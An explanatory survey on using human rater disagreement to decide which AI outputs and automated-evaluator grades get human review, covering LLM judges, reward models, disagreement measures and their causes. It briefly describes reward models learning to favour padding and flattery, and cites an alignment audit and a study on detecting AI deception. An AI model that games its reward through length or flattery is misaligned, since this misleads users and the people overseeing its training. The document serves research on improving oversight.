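# Human disagreement as a guide to which AI outputs need human oversight

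## What automated evaluators do and why human disagreement might locate their errors

Organisations that build or deploy large language models need to know how good the models' answers, summaries, code and other outputs are. People used to read the outputs to judge them, but other models now do most of this work. An automated evaluator is any model that grades AI outputs in place of a person. Human raters, who still judge outputs themselves, see only a small share of what it grades.

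Automated evaluators make mistakes, and reviewers don't have time to check every grade, so they have to choose which ones to check. One proposal is to prioritize the outputs that people disagree about. If ten people split six to four over which of two answers is better, the automated grade on that pair may deserve less trust than the grade on a pair where all ten agree, and perhaps a reviewer should check the divided pair first. This proposal combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

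### How a judge grades an output

A judge is a language model prompted to rate an output or pick the better of two. It needs no special training because the prompt contains the grading instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical templates. In one, the model is told that it is an expert evaluator, receives a question and a response, and must reason step by step before giving a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, it receives two responses and must pick the better one. A further variant adds a reference answer, which helps on factual questions that the judge may not be able to answer.

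Most such prompts also include a rubric, a written list of criteria that can change what counts as a good answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gave five judge models the instruction "Return exactly one character: A or B. Do not explain." Its standard rubric asked for the better response, while a stricter one made any material factual error grounds for rejection. It also recorded the probabilities each model assigned to A and B, which measure how strongly the model favors one response over the other.

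Developers use these verdicts to compare models, supply rewards in training and filter machine-written training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). Safety testing relies on them too. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes 2,300 sessions per model in which one AI system probes the model and a separate judge scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

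*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges matched human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. It also notes that the order of the two answers can sway the verdict and that judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judges marked model responses to 101 professional tasks against a rubric, criterion by criterion. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.589 with each other. So a judge that often disagrees with an expert may be doing about as well as a second expert would. The proposal to use human disagreement to locate judges' errors depends on whether the judge departs from the experts on the same items that divide them, which the average does not show.

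### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model scores outputs, and developers use the scores to train another model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method uses comparisons because people find it easier and cheaper to compare answers than to write ideal ones. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains the reward model to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. This formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other.

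In the next stage, the language model is trained. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads the answers during this loop, so the reward model has to generalise from the pairs that raters saw to whatever the language model writes.

A mistake in a reward model therefore spreads further than one in a single judge's verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives length as an example. Raters like informative answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to favour length. Tired raters may make this worse by assuming that longer answers are better. Training then pushes the language model towards padding.

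### How several ratings become one label

Reward models learn from human choices, and developers test judges against human ratings. When several people have rated the same output, the usual practice is to take the majority answer and drop the rest. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) describes the standard test of a judge, in which developers collect several human ratings per output, merge them into one "gold label", and count how often the judge's rating matches it.

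Suppose five people judge whether a comment is toxic. The majority label is "toxic" whether the vote is five to zero or three to two, so it doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. A soft label keeps this information by recording the share of raters who chose each answer, which would be 100% "toxic" in the first case and 60% in the second.

Majority voting can make human ratings more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Individual ratings matched the reference answer 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, over about five and a half ratings per sentence, matched it 80.6% of the time, because raters rarely all make the same mistake. Factual checks have right answers, but Guerdan and colleagues point out that many rating tasks don't. People can reasonably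 disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture in which someone makes it. On such tasks, a majority vote discards real differences of opinion along with the mistakes.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

For a long time, people who built machine learning datasets judged quality by whether annotators agreed, and treated disagreement as a defect. They blamed it on vague instructions or poor training, and wrote longer instructions. They often could not detect disagreement at all, because many examples were seen by only one annotator. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) report that the share of such examples was often more than 90%.

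Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement between annotators "is not noise but signal", though they allowed that it sometimes comes from a careless worker. They showed crowdworkers sentences from medical text and asked what relation each expressed between two marked terms. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another said that people in the Second World War used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents", which was reasonable because the sentence only hints at what antibiotics do to the disease. Aroyo and Welty also argued that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels. One official set of guidelines required annotators to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington as locating her in Washington.

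Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named the phenomenon "human label variation", preferring "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold. The term excludes plain errors such as lapses of attention. Plank divides researchers into those who resolve variation, by voting or discarding divided items, and those who embrace it, for instance by training models on soft labels. Voting was still the most common choice in 2022, and practice has changed slowly. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and criticises the field for still largely treating disagreement as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) takes a less partisan position, using a statistical model that divides the variation in labels among several sources, including item difficulty, annotator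 bias and momentary noise. The same split vote can therefore be partly noise and partly information.

This literature mostly shows that disagreement carries information about the item, the labelling scheme or the rater. Using it to direct oversight also requires that automated evaluators make errors on the items that divide people. This is plausible because a sentence with two reasonable readings gives an automated judge no clear basis for choosing one, and a reward model trained on split preferences receives contradictory signals about the same kind of answer. A reason for doubt is that a judge biased towards the first answer presented can show that bias even on outputs that people agree about.

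### Why people cannot check everything

In a trial with Netflix members, a language model wrote one-line explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and an LLM judge passed or failed each one. The judge handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese report on an October 2026 post by Netflix's engineers. People re-graded about 300 a week, or fewer than one in five hundred.

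Even the outputs that an evaluator flags can overwhelm reviewers. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, handles millions of messages from teachers and pupils each month and runs 21 automated evaluators over them. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that at first only 0.6% of the flags were correct, so analysts gave nearly all their attention to false alarms. Changes to the evaluators and their rubrics raised the figure to 49%. In specialist fields, the obstacle is the price of each check. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an expert oncologist's labour at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each.

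### Three claims

An output is contested if a substantial share of its raters disagree with the majority. The case for sending reviewers to contested outputs rests on three claims.

- Concentration: evaluator errors gather on contested outputs, so that the error rate is higher there than elsewhere.
- Usefulness: human review of contested outputs removes more error than the same amount of review spent elsewhere.
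- Completeness: few serious errors lie among the outputs on which people agree.

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues shows how some of these claims can hold while others fail, although it used a different warning signal, the AI rater's own uncertainty. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and took the share of runs that backed the most common verdict as its confidence. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences with confidence of 0.62 or less. These figures imply about 236 errors in total, with about 111 of them in the 15% of sentences where confidence was lowest, so errors were concentrated where this signal flagged them.

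Handing the doubtful sentences to people was also useful. The human majority was right on 71.3% of these 280 sentences, and using its verdicts there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. By the same arithmetic, the AI rater was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and the human majority on about 82%, so human verdicts there would have added errors. But this approach missed some 125 errors, more than half of the total, which were among the sentences on which the AI rater was confident. A low error rate over a large set can produce more errors than a high rate over a small one, and this can also happen when human disagreement is used to choose which sentences people check.

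An evaluator's errors can be concentrated where humans disagree without human review helping, because reviewers make mistakes too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three raters with AI models on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The committees were right where Anthropic's Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and wrong where Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have given 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The study also tested rules that used confidence scores to choose between the human and AI answers, in 260 combinations of dataset, signal and human–AI pairing. On average, even the best rule for each combination was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. The rules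 could not pick out the AI's errors without also letting in the committees' mistakes.

Contested outputs may make this harder still, because a reviewer drawn from the same pool as the raters only adds another opinion. When a comment divides raters evenly because both readings are defensible, a reviewer who overrules the judge replaces one defensible rating with another and corrects no error. If error means disagreement with individual raters, errors concentrate on contested outputs almost by definition. Even a judge that always sides with the majority contradicts 40% of raters when 60% prefer the same answer, but only 5% when 95% do. Whether errors concentrate there becomes an empirical question only when they are measured against an independent standard, such as answers verified by experts.

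Human disagreement could be a useful guide to review even if a judge's errors were not concentrated on contested outputs. Suppose the errors fall evenly on contested and uncontested outputs, but people share the judge's errors on the uncontested ones. Human reviewers would catch none of those shared errors, but might catch a fair number on the contested outputs. Completeness is easy to achieve by setting a low enough bar for "contested". If nine outputs in ten qualify, few errors can lie outside that group, but reviewers learn almost nothing about where to look.

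Errors that people share are the main threat to completeness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that raters may endorse responses that fit their own beliefs, and that this may train reward models to favour flattery. If every rater likes the flattering answer, a reward model trained on their ratings will make the same mistake, and there will be no disagreement to reveal it. Some agreement may not reflect what the raters think. Munir and colleagues cite reports from crowdworkers that departing from a client's instructions leads to rejected payment, which gives a worker who sees an output differently a reason not to say so.

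## How to measure the spread of human judgments on one output

To find out whether evaluator errors cluster on contested outputs, researchers need to measure how divided people are on each output. They start from the soft label, which gives the share $p_i$ of the $n$ raters who chose each answer $i$. If seven of ten raters call an answer helpful and three call it unhelpful, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. But the ten raters are only a sample of the pool the evaluator stands in for, and the true split in that pool may differ from 70–30.

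### Four measures for one output

Several formulas turn a soft label into a single number. All four in this table equal zero when the raters are unanimous.

| Measure | Formula | Vote of 7 to 3 | Vote of 5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gini impurity | $1-\sum_i p_i^2$ | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise disagreement | disagreeing pairs ÷ all pairs | 0.47 | 0.56 |
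| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})^2}$ | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Entropy rises as a randomly chosen rater's answer becomes harder to guess. Its value depends on the base of the logarithm (with base 2, the 7–3 vote scores 0.88), so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same base. Gini impurity is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the ten will differ, when the same rater's rating can be drawn twice. Pairwise disagreement is the same chance when the two ratings must come from different raters. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them disagree, which gives 0.47. The standard deviation requires numerical ratings $x_k$, so here "helpful" counts as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0.

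With two possible answers and a fixed number of raters, the four measures rank outputs in the same order, so it hardly matters which one is used. With three answers, the rankings can differ. A 50–50–0 split has a higher Gini impurity than a 70–15–15 split (0.50 against 0.47) but a lower entropy (0.69 against 0.82), because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. On a rating scale, only the standard deviation reflects how far apart the ratings are. If seven people rate an output 4 out of 5 and three rate it 5, the standard deviation is 0.46. If the three rate it 1 instead, the standard deviation triples, while the other measures stay the same.

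None of these numbers reflects how sure each rater was. A rater who finds both answers acceptable but has to pick one adds as much to the spread as a rater with a firm view. This is a reason to let raters mark every answer they would accept.

### Agreement across a whole dataset

Papers often report one agreement figure for an entire dataset. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that such a figure can reveal unclear guidelines or systematic differences between annotators, but does not prove that the labels are valid. The figure also does not show which outputs annotators disagreed on.

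The two best-known measures of agreement both correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected from how often each rater uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of raters and some missing ratings, is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the dataset regardless of item.

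The correction can make alpha low when one label is rare, even if raters agree on almost every output. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs as safe or unsafe and agree on 96. If they agree that 48 are safe and 48 are unsafe, half of all their labels are "unsafe", so two labels drawn at random differ about half the time and alpha is 1 − 0.04/0.50 = 0.92. If they instead agree that 95 are safe and one is unsafe, only six of the 200 labels are "unsafe". Two labels drawn at random then rarely differ, so $D_e$ falls to 0.058 and alpha drops to 0.32.

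In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how language models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether each of 200 pairs of test situations made a controlled comparison. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.000. The formula gives both figures when one annotator labels all 200 pairs the same way and the other differs on one pair.

Alpha also changes with the question and the raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses, with an alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches under the same guidelines, mainly because different teams labelled different batches.

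Counting how many outputs have a majority answer can mislead in the opposite direction, by making agreement look stronger than it is. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three annotators compare pairs of answers, with four options: the first is better, the second is better, both are good or both are bad. Fewer than 10% of the pairs lacked a majority, but Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only fair to moderate. A majority takes only two matching votes out of three, so 62.5% of the pairs would have had one even if the annotators had answered at random.

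### How little three raters reveal

Suppose 70% of the pool would say yes to an output. The chance that three randomly chosen raters all give the same answer is $0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$, so the output looks uncontested more than a third of the time. The chance of unanimity is 17% with five raters and 3% with ten. The sample's majority can also differ from the pool's, since most raters say no in 22% of samples of three and 16% of samples of five.

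Small samples also raise false alarms. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs split the pool 70–30 and the other 800 split it 95–5. If three people rate each output and any dissent marks it as contested, they will flag about 126 of the 200 divided outputs and 114 of the other 800, so nearly half of the flags will be wrong. With ten raters per output and a threshold of three dissenters, they will flag about as many of the divided outputs (123) but only about nine of the others.

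The observed spread is also too low on average. Computing the Gini impurity means drawing two ratings from the $n$ collected, and one time in $n$ the draw picks the same rating twice, which cannot disagree with itself. The rest of the time, the two ratings come from different people, who disagree with a probability equal to the pool's true Gini impurity, $G$. The expected value of the observed figure, $\hat{G}$, is therefore

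$$E[\hat{G}] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,G.$$

For the 70–30 pool, where $G$ is 0.42, $\hat{G}$ averages 0.28 with three raters, 0.34 with five and 0.416 with a hundred. If some outputs have three raters and others have ten, the outputs with three will look less contested than they are. Pairwise disagreement, which equals $\hat{G} \times n/(n-1)$, removes this bias but is still noisy. On a yes-or-no question, three raters can only produce a value of 0 or 0.67.

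### ChaosNLI, with 100 labels per item

Few datasets have enough raters per item to show the true spread. The usual reference is ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*). The items are short texts from existing language-understanding tests, not AI outputs. For about two thirds, annotators read a context and decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For the rest, they pick which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

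Annotators who failed a test of five easy items could not take part. One in ten of the later items was a hidden check with an answer that almost everyone agrees on, and anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% had to stop. This screening limits how much of the spread comes from carelessness.

In one item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither". In another, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose "definitely correct", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". If 7% of a pool of annotators favours an answer, at least three of five annotators drawn from it will choose that answer about 0.3% of the time. In a source dataset of about 10,000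 items, chance could produce a few such cases, though the new instructions and screening may also have changed people's answers.

The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items from one source dataset and 32% of those from another. These rates would be lower on ordinary items, because Nie and colleagues chose items from these two datasets on which the original annotators had split three to two. But the larger pool also disagreed on some items that all five original annotators had labeled the same way. In a pilot with 100 such items, 50 new labels per item had an average entropy of 0.31, against 0.80 for the three-to-two items from the same dataset.

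Even 100 labels do not always settle which answer is the majority. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 items from each of the three source datasets. The second group's majority matched the first group's on 97%, 94% and 86% of the items in the three datasets, respectively. Averages of numerical ratings can be stable with fewer people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants re-rated 30 items, and the new mean ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the old ones.

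Later researchers have used ChaosNLI to test which items an automated judge should send to people. One alternative that covers AI outputs themselves is DICES, for which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

### More outputs or more raters

A hundred raters per output is rarely affordable. With a fixed budget, each extra rating of one output means one fewer rating of another.

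Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off between more items and more raters per item for tests that compare two models. Korn and Welty (2026) describe the method in *Building better AI benchmarks*. A simulator based on real rating data creates two models, one slightly worse, and checks whether a given number of items and raters can reliably tell them apart. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for at least one way of scoring the models, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best balance of items and raters depended on the scoring. More items generally help most if the score is how often a model matches the majority answer, but a score that compares whole distributions of answers needs more raters. An earlier simulation study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024),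 found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make the best use of a fixed budget.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends the opposite for ranking systems by quality. Rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. The results are compatible because a ranking depends on averages over many documents, and the study compared only one and two ratings per document.

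Most of these simulations treated each item's ratings as if they came from new people. In practice, one person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling raters together with their ratings. On a dataset in which the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect the worse model by majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the best number of raters per item for comparing distributions rose from 40 to 100.

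All this work compares models or systems, where errors on single items can average out, but finding contested outputs requires a good estimate for each output. For an output that splits the pool 70–30, the standard error of the observed share is 26 percentage points with three raters, 14 with ten and 5 with a hundred. In the example with 1,000 outputs, 3,000 ratings would be enough for three raters on every output, which would find about 126 of the 200 contested outputs along with 114 false alarms. The same number of ratings would allow ten raters on 300 randomly chosen outputs, which would find about 37 with three false alarms. Using three raters on every output is better if reviewing a false alarm takes little effort, because it finds more than three times as many contested outputs.

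### Different people or inconsistent people

A 70–30 split can arise because 70% of people would always say yes and 30% would always say no, or because everyone is unsure and says yes seven times in ten. If each person rates the output once, both situations lead to the same expected votes, and no measure of spread can distinguish them. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, states that the variance of a single numerical rating is the variance between people plus the average variance of one person's repeated ratings, and that with one rating per person, only their sum can be estimated. Lail does not separate the two because both are aleatoric, meaning that collecting more labels removes neither. The difference may still matter to a reviewer, since careful thought might settle an unsure person's answer but not a conflict between firm views.

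Asking the same people again distinguishes the two situations. In the first, everyone repeats their earlier answer, while in the second, answers match only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer again in 68% of them, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Two different people with identical leanings would also agree only about 68% of the time, so some of the spread in such data probably comes from inconsistency.

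The form of the question can also shift a person's answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs of AI answers twice, once scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once choosing between the two. The preferences implied by a person's scores matched that person's direct choices 60% of the time. How much people disagreed on a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with how much they disagreed on it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. But no one repeated the task in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency.

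Annotators can also give a second reading by reviewing the answers later. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled each of 500 ChaosNLI items and explained their choices. About two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. They found errors in their own work on 188 of the 500 items, so some of the spread on items like those in ChaosNLI consists of answers that people would take back.

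Even when nobody has rated the same item twice, recording who gave each rating can help show how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) split each participant's ratings of emotional scenarios into two random halves and measured how the participant departed from the consensus in each. These departures had a correlation of 0.66 between the halves, so much of the disagreement came from stable differences. This kind of analysis describes raters in general and cannot show how much of the spread on one particular output comes from those differences.

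### How much the choice of raters matters

Every measure of spread describes a particular pool of judges, and a different pool might divide over different outputs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Because the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, Jha focused on the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 23.6% of these, the crowd label differed from the expert label, and on 9.2% the two groups named opposite winners. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

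Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because items on which the two people in each pair agree are probably easier than average. But with only two people per group, chance could produce much of this figure. If both pools split 70–30 in favour of the same answer, the pairs would still choose opposite answers on 26% of the items where each pair was unanimous. A fair test would compare two crowdworkers with two others, but MultiPref has only two for each item. The results show how much a label can change when a developer hires two different people, but not how much of that change comes from expertise.

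The item-level changes largely cancelled out in the averages. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, as did both groups in MT-Bench. Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten models, where the gaps would be smaller, changing the pool would have a 0.86 probability of moving at least one model.

The choice of pool also affects how good an automated judge appears. Jha ran three open-weight language models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Jha first attributed the gap to label noise, but withdrew that explanation because the gap was smallest for the judges whose verdicts changed least when the two answers swapped places.

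Jha also tried two other preference datasets and could use neither. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without recording who gave which rating.

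## Why people disagree about AI outputs

A soft label shows how much people disagree about an output, but not why. The reason matters when deciding what to review. If three of ten raters called an answer unhelpful because they misread it, a careful reviewer can correct them. If they dislike long answers, there is no mistake to correct, and the developer has to decide how long answers should be.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators. Dividing them into six causes is more practical, because each needs a different remedy.

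### Six causes and their remedies

Some disagreements come from raters' mistakes, which relabelling fixes. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators read that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, then judged whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said it did. When the annotators went back over their work, all four rejected that label, including the person who had given it.

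When a request is underspecified, raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database server. One answer described itself in the first person as robust and scalable. The other printed a database command prompt and asked what to do next. Collecting more ratings would only measure how popular each interpretation is. The remedy is to ask the user what they meant or, if the request belongs to a test set, to rewrite it.

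Sometimes the request is clear but the rating rule is not. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot conversations where the model changed the subject after the user said something objectionable. Experts labelled these replies safe, but some raters called them unsafe because the model had not challenged the remark. The rule did not specify whether changing the subject was enough, so the remedy is to rewrite the rule. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated text-coding tasks from 14 political science studies, also traces disagreement to ambiguous texts and coding rules. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared two rating formats and found that the format can also change which items people disagree on.

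Raters may also lack information. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical knowledge marks it true while one without marks it false, and both would give the same answer if asked again. An expert or a reference source can settle the matter. Sometimes the missing fact is about the user. Two physicians judging an answer about a drug dose may disagree because one assumes the patient is a child and the other assumes an adult. A third physician would also have to guess. Giving raters the patient's age would resolve this.

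Disagreements about taste are harder to fix. In data from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. There is no correct length. A developer can choose a default, let users set their own, or keep the split in preferences as a soft label.

Finally, raters' values can conflict. Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer offered some, and the other said physical discipline is not acceptable. The developer has to make a policy decision, and raters who hold the other view will still disagree with it. Consulting an expert does not avoid this, since experts also disagree about which answer is better, as Jha found in MultiPref.

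### What divides people who compare two answers

Zhang and colleagues studied how common such causes are in two datasets that developers use to train reward models, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, both built mainly from real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the individual ratings and the most disputed examples, but its creators let Zhang and colleagues use both.

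A pair counted as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. For HelpSteer2, a one-point gap between a person's two scores counted as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one. Overall, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Under a stricter definition that required strong preferences on both sides, HelpSteer2 was the more divided dataset, with 15% of pairs diverging compared with 11% for MultiPref.

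The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed with each other.

| Category | What divides the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Answers follow different readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
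| Verbosity | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the answer assumes the reader knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to decline | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
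| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Faults in an answer that people miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Disagreement over safety and how to refuse appears only in MultiPref, so the mix of causes depends heavily on what users asked.

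Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Two answers to the same question nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for a difference in style will usually find one. The scheme also has no category for an annotator who was tired or clicked the wrong button. Its "errors" category refers to faults in the answers, so it doesn't distinguish annotators who mistakenly overlooked a false statement from those who noticed it and preferred the answer anyway. The study does show that most diverging pairs contain some feature on which reasonable people could differ.

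Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, split a rater's choice between two answers into two steps. The rater first notices how the answers differ on attributes such as detail or clarity, then decides which differences matter most. Seven people judged 21 pairs of answers on which language-model judges had disagreed. Any two raters picked the same winner only 57.6% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. But when asked which answer had more of a given attribute, they agreed 92.8% of the time. People can therefore see the same differences between two answers but choose different winners because they disagree about which differences matter most.

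The 92.8% figure would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Cao and colleagues hand-picked the pairs to make the differences easy to inspect and asked about only two or three attributes for each. They found the same pattern in a much larger experiment with language-model judges. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific. On insight, 18 judges kept their verdict when the order of the plans was swapped, and all 18 found the first plan more insightful.

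The pattern was much weaker for correctness. When two of these judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Some of their disagreement was therefore about facts. The human study is too small to show whether people differ in the same way, but the results suggest a way to sort contested outputs. If raters agree on the attributes but disagree on the winner, the developer has to decide which attributes count most. If they disagree about accuracy, a reviewer can check the facts.

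### Missing information in medical questions

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases from HealthBench, a dataset for testing AI answers to health questions. In each case, physicians read an answer and marked whether it met one written criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the met-or-not-met labels among its sources and found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the labels. But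 they accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, which suggests that few criteria are much more divisive than the rest.

The remaining 81.8% of the label variance belongs to the particular case. Only part of this is disagreement, because some answers meet their criterion and others do not. Two physicians in the study who graded the same case differed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. About 60% of the variance therefore lies between physicians who graded the same case. Because their general strictness explains so little, most of it must come from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases.

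Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features of the cases that might explain these reactions. For 8,526 cases, physicians had already labelled the uncertainty in the user's question through a separate group process. They labelled it reducible when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and irreducible when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
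|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. The physicians were checking an answer against a criterion rather than choosing a treatment, and they can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even if none of them could resolve it. But when the question leaves out the patient's history, each physician has to make assumptions about it, and those assumptions may differ. This kind of disagreement would persist with more ratings but might disappear if the question included the missing facts.

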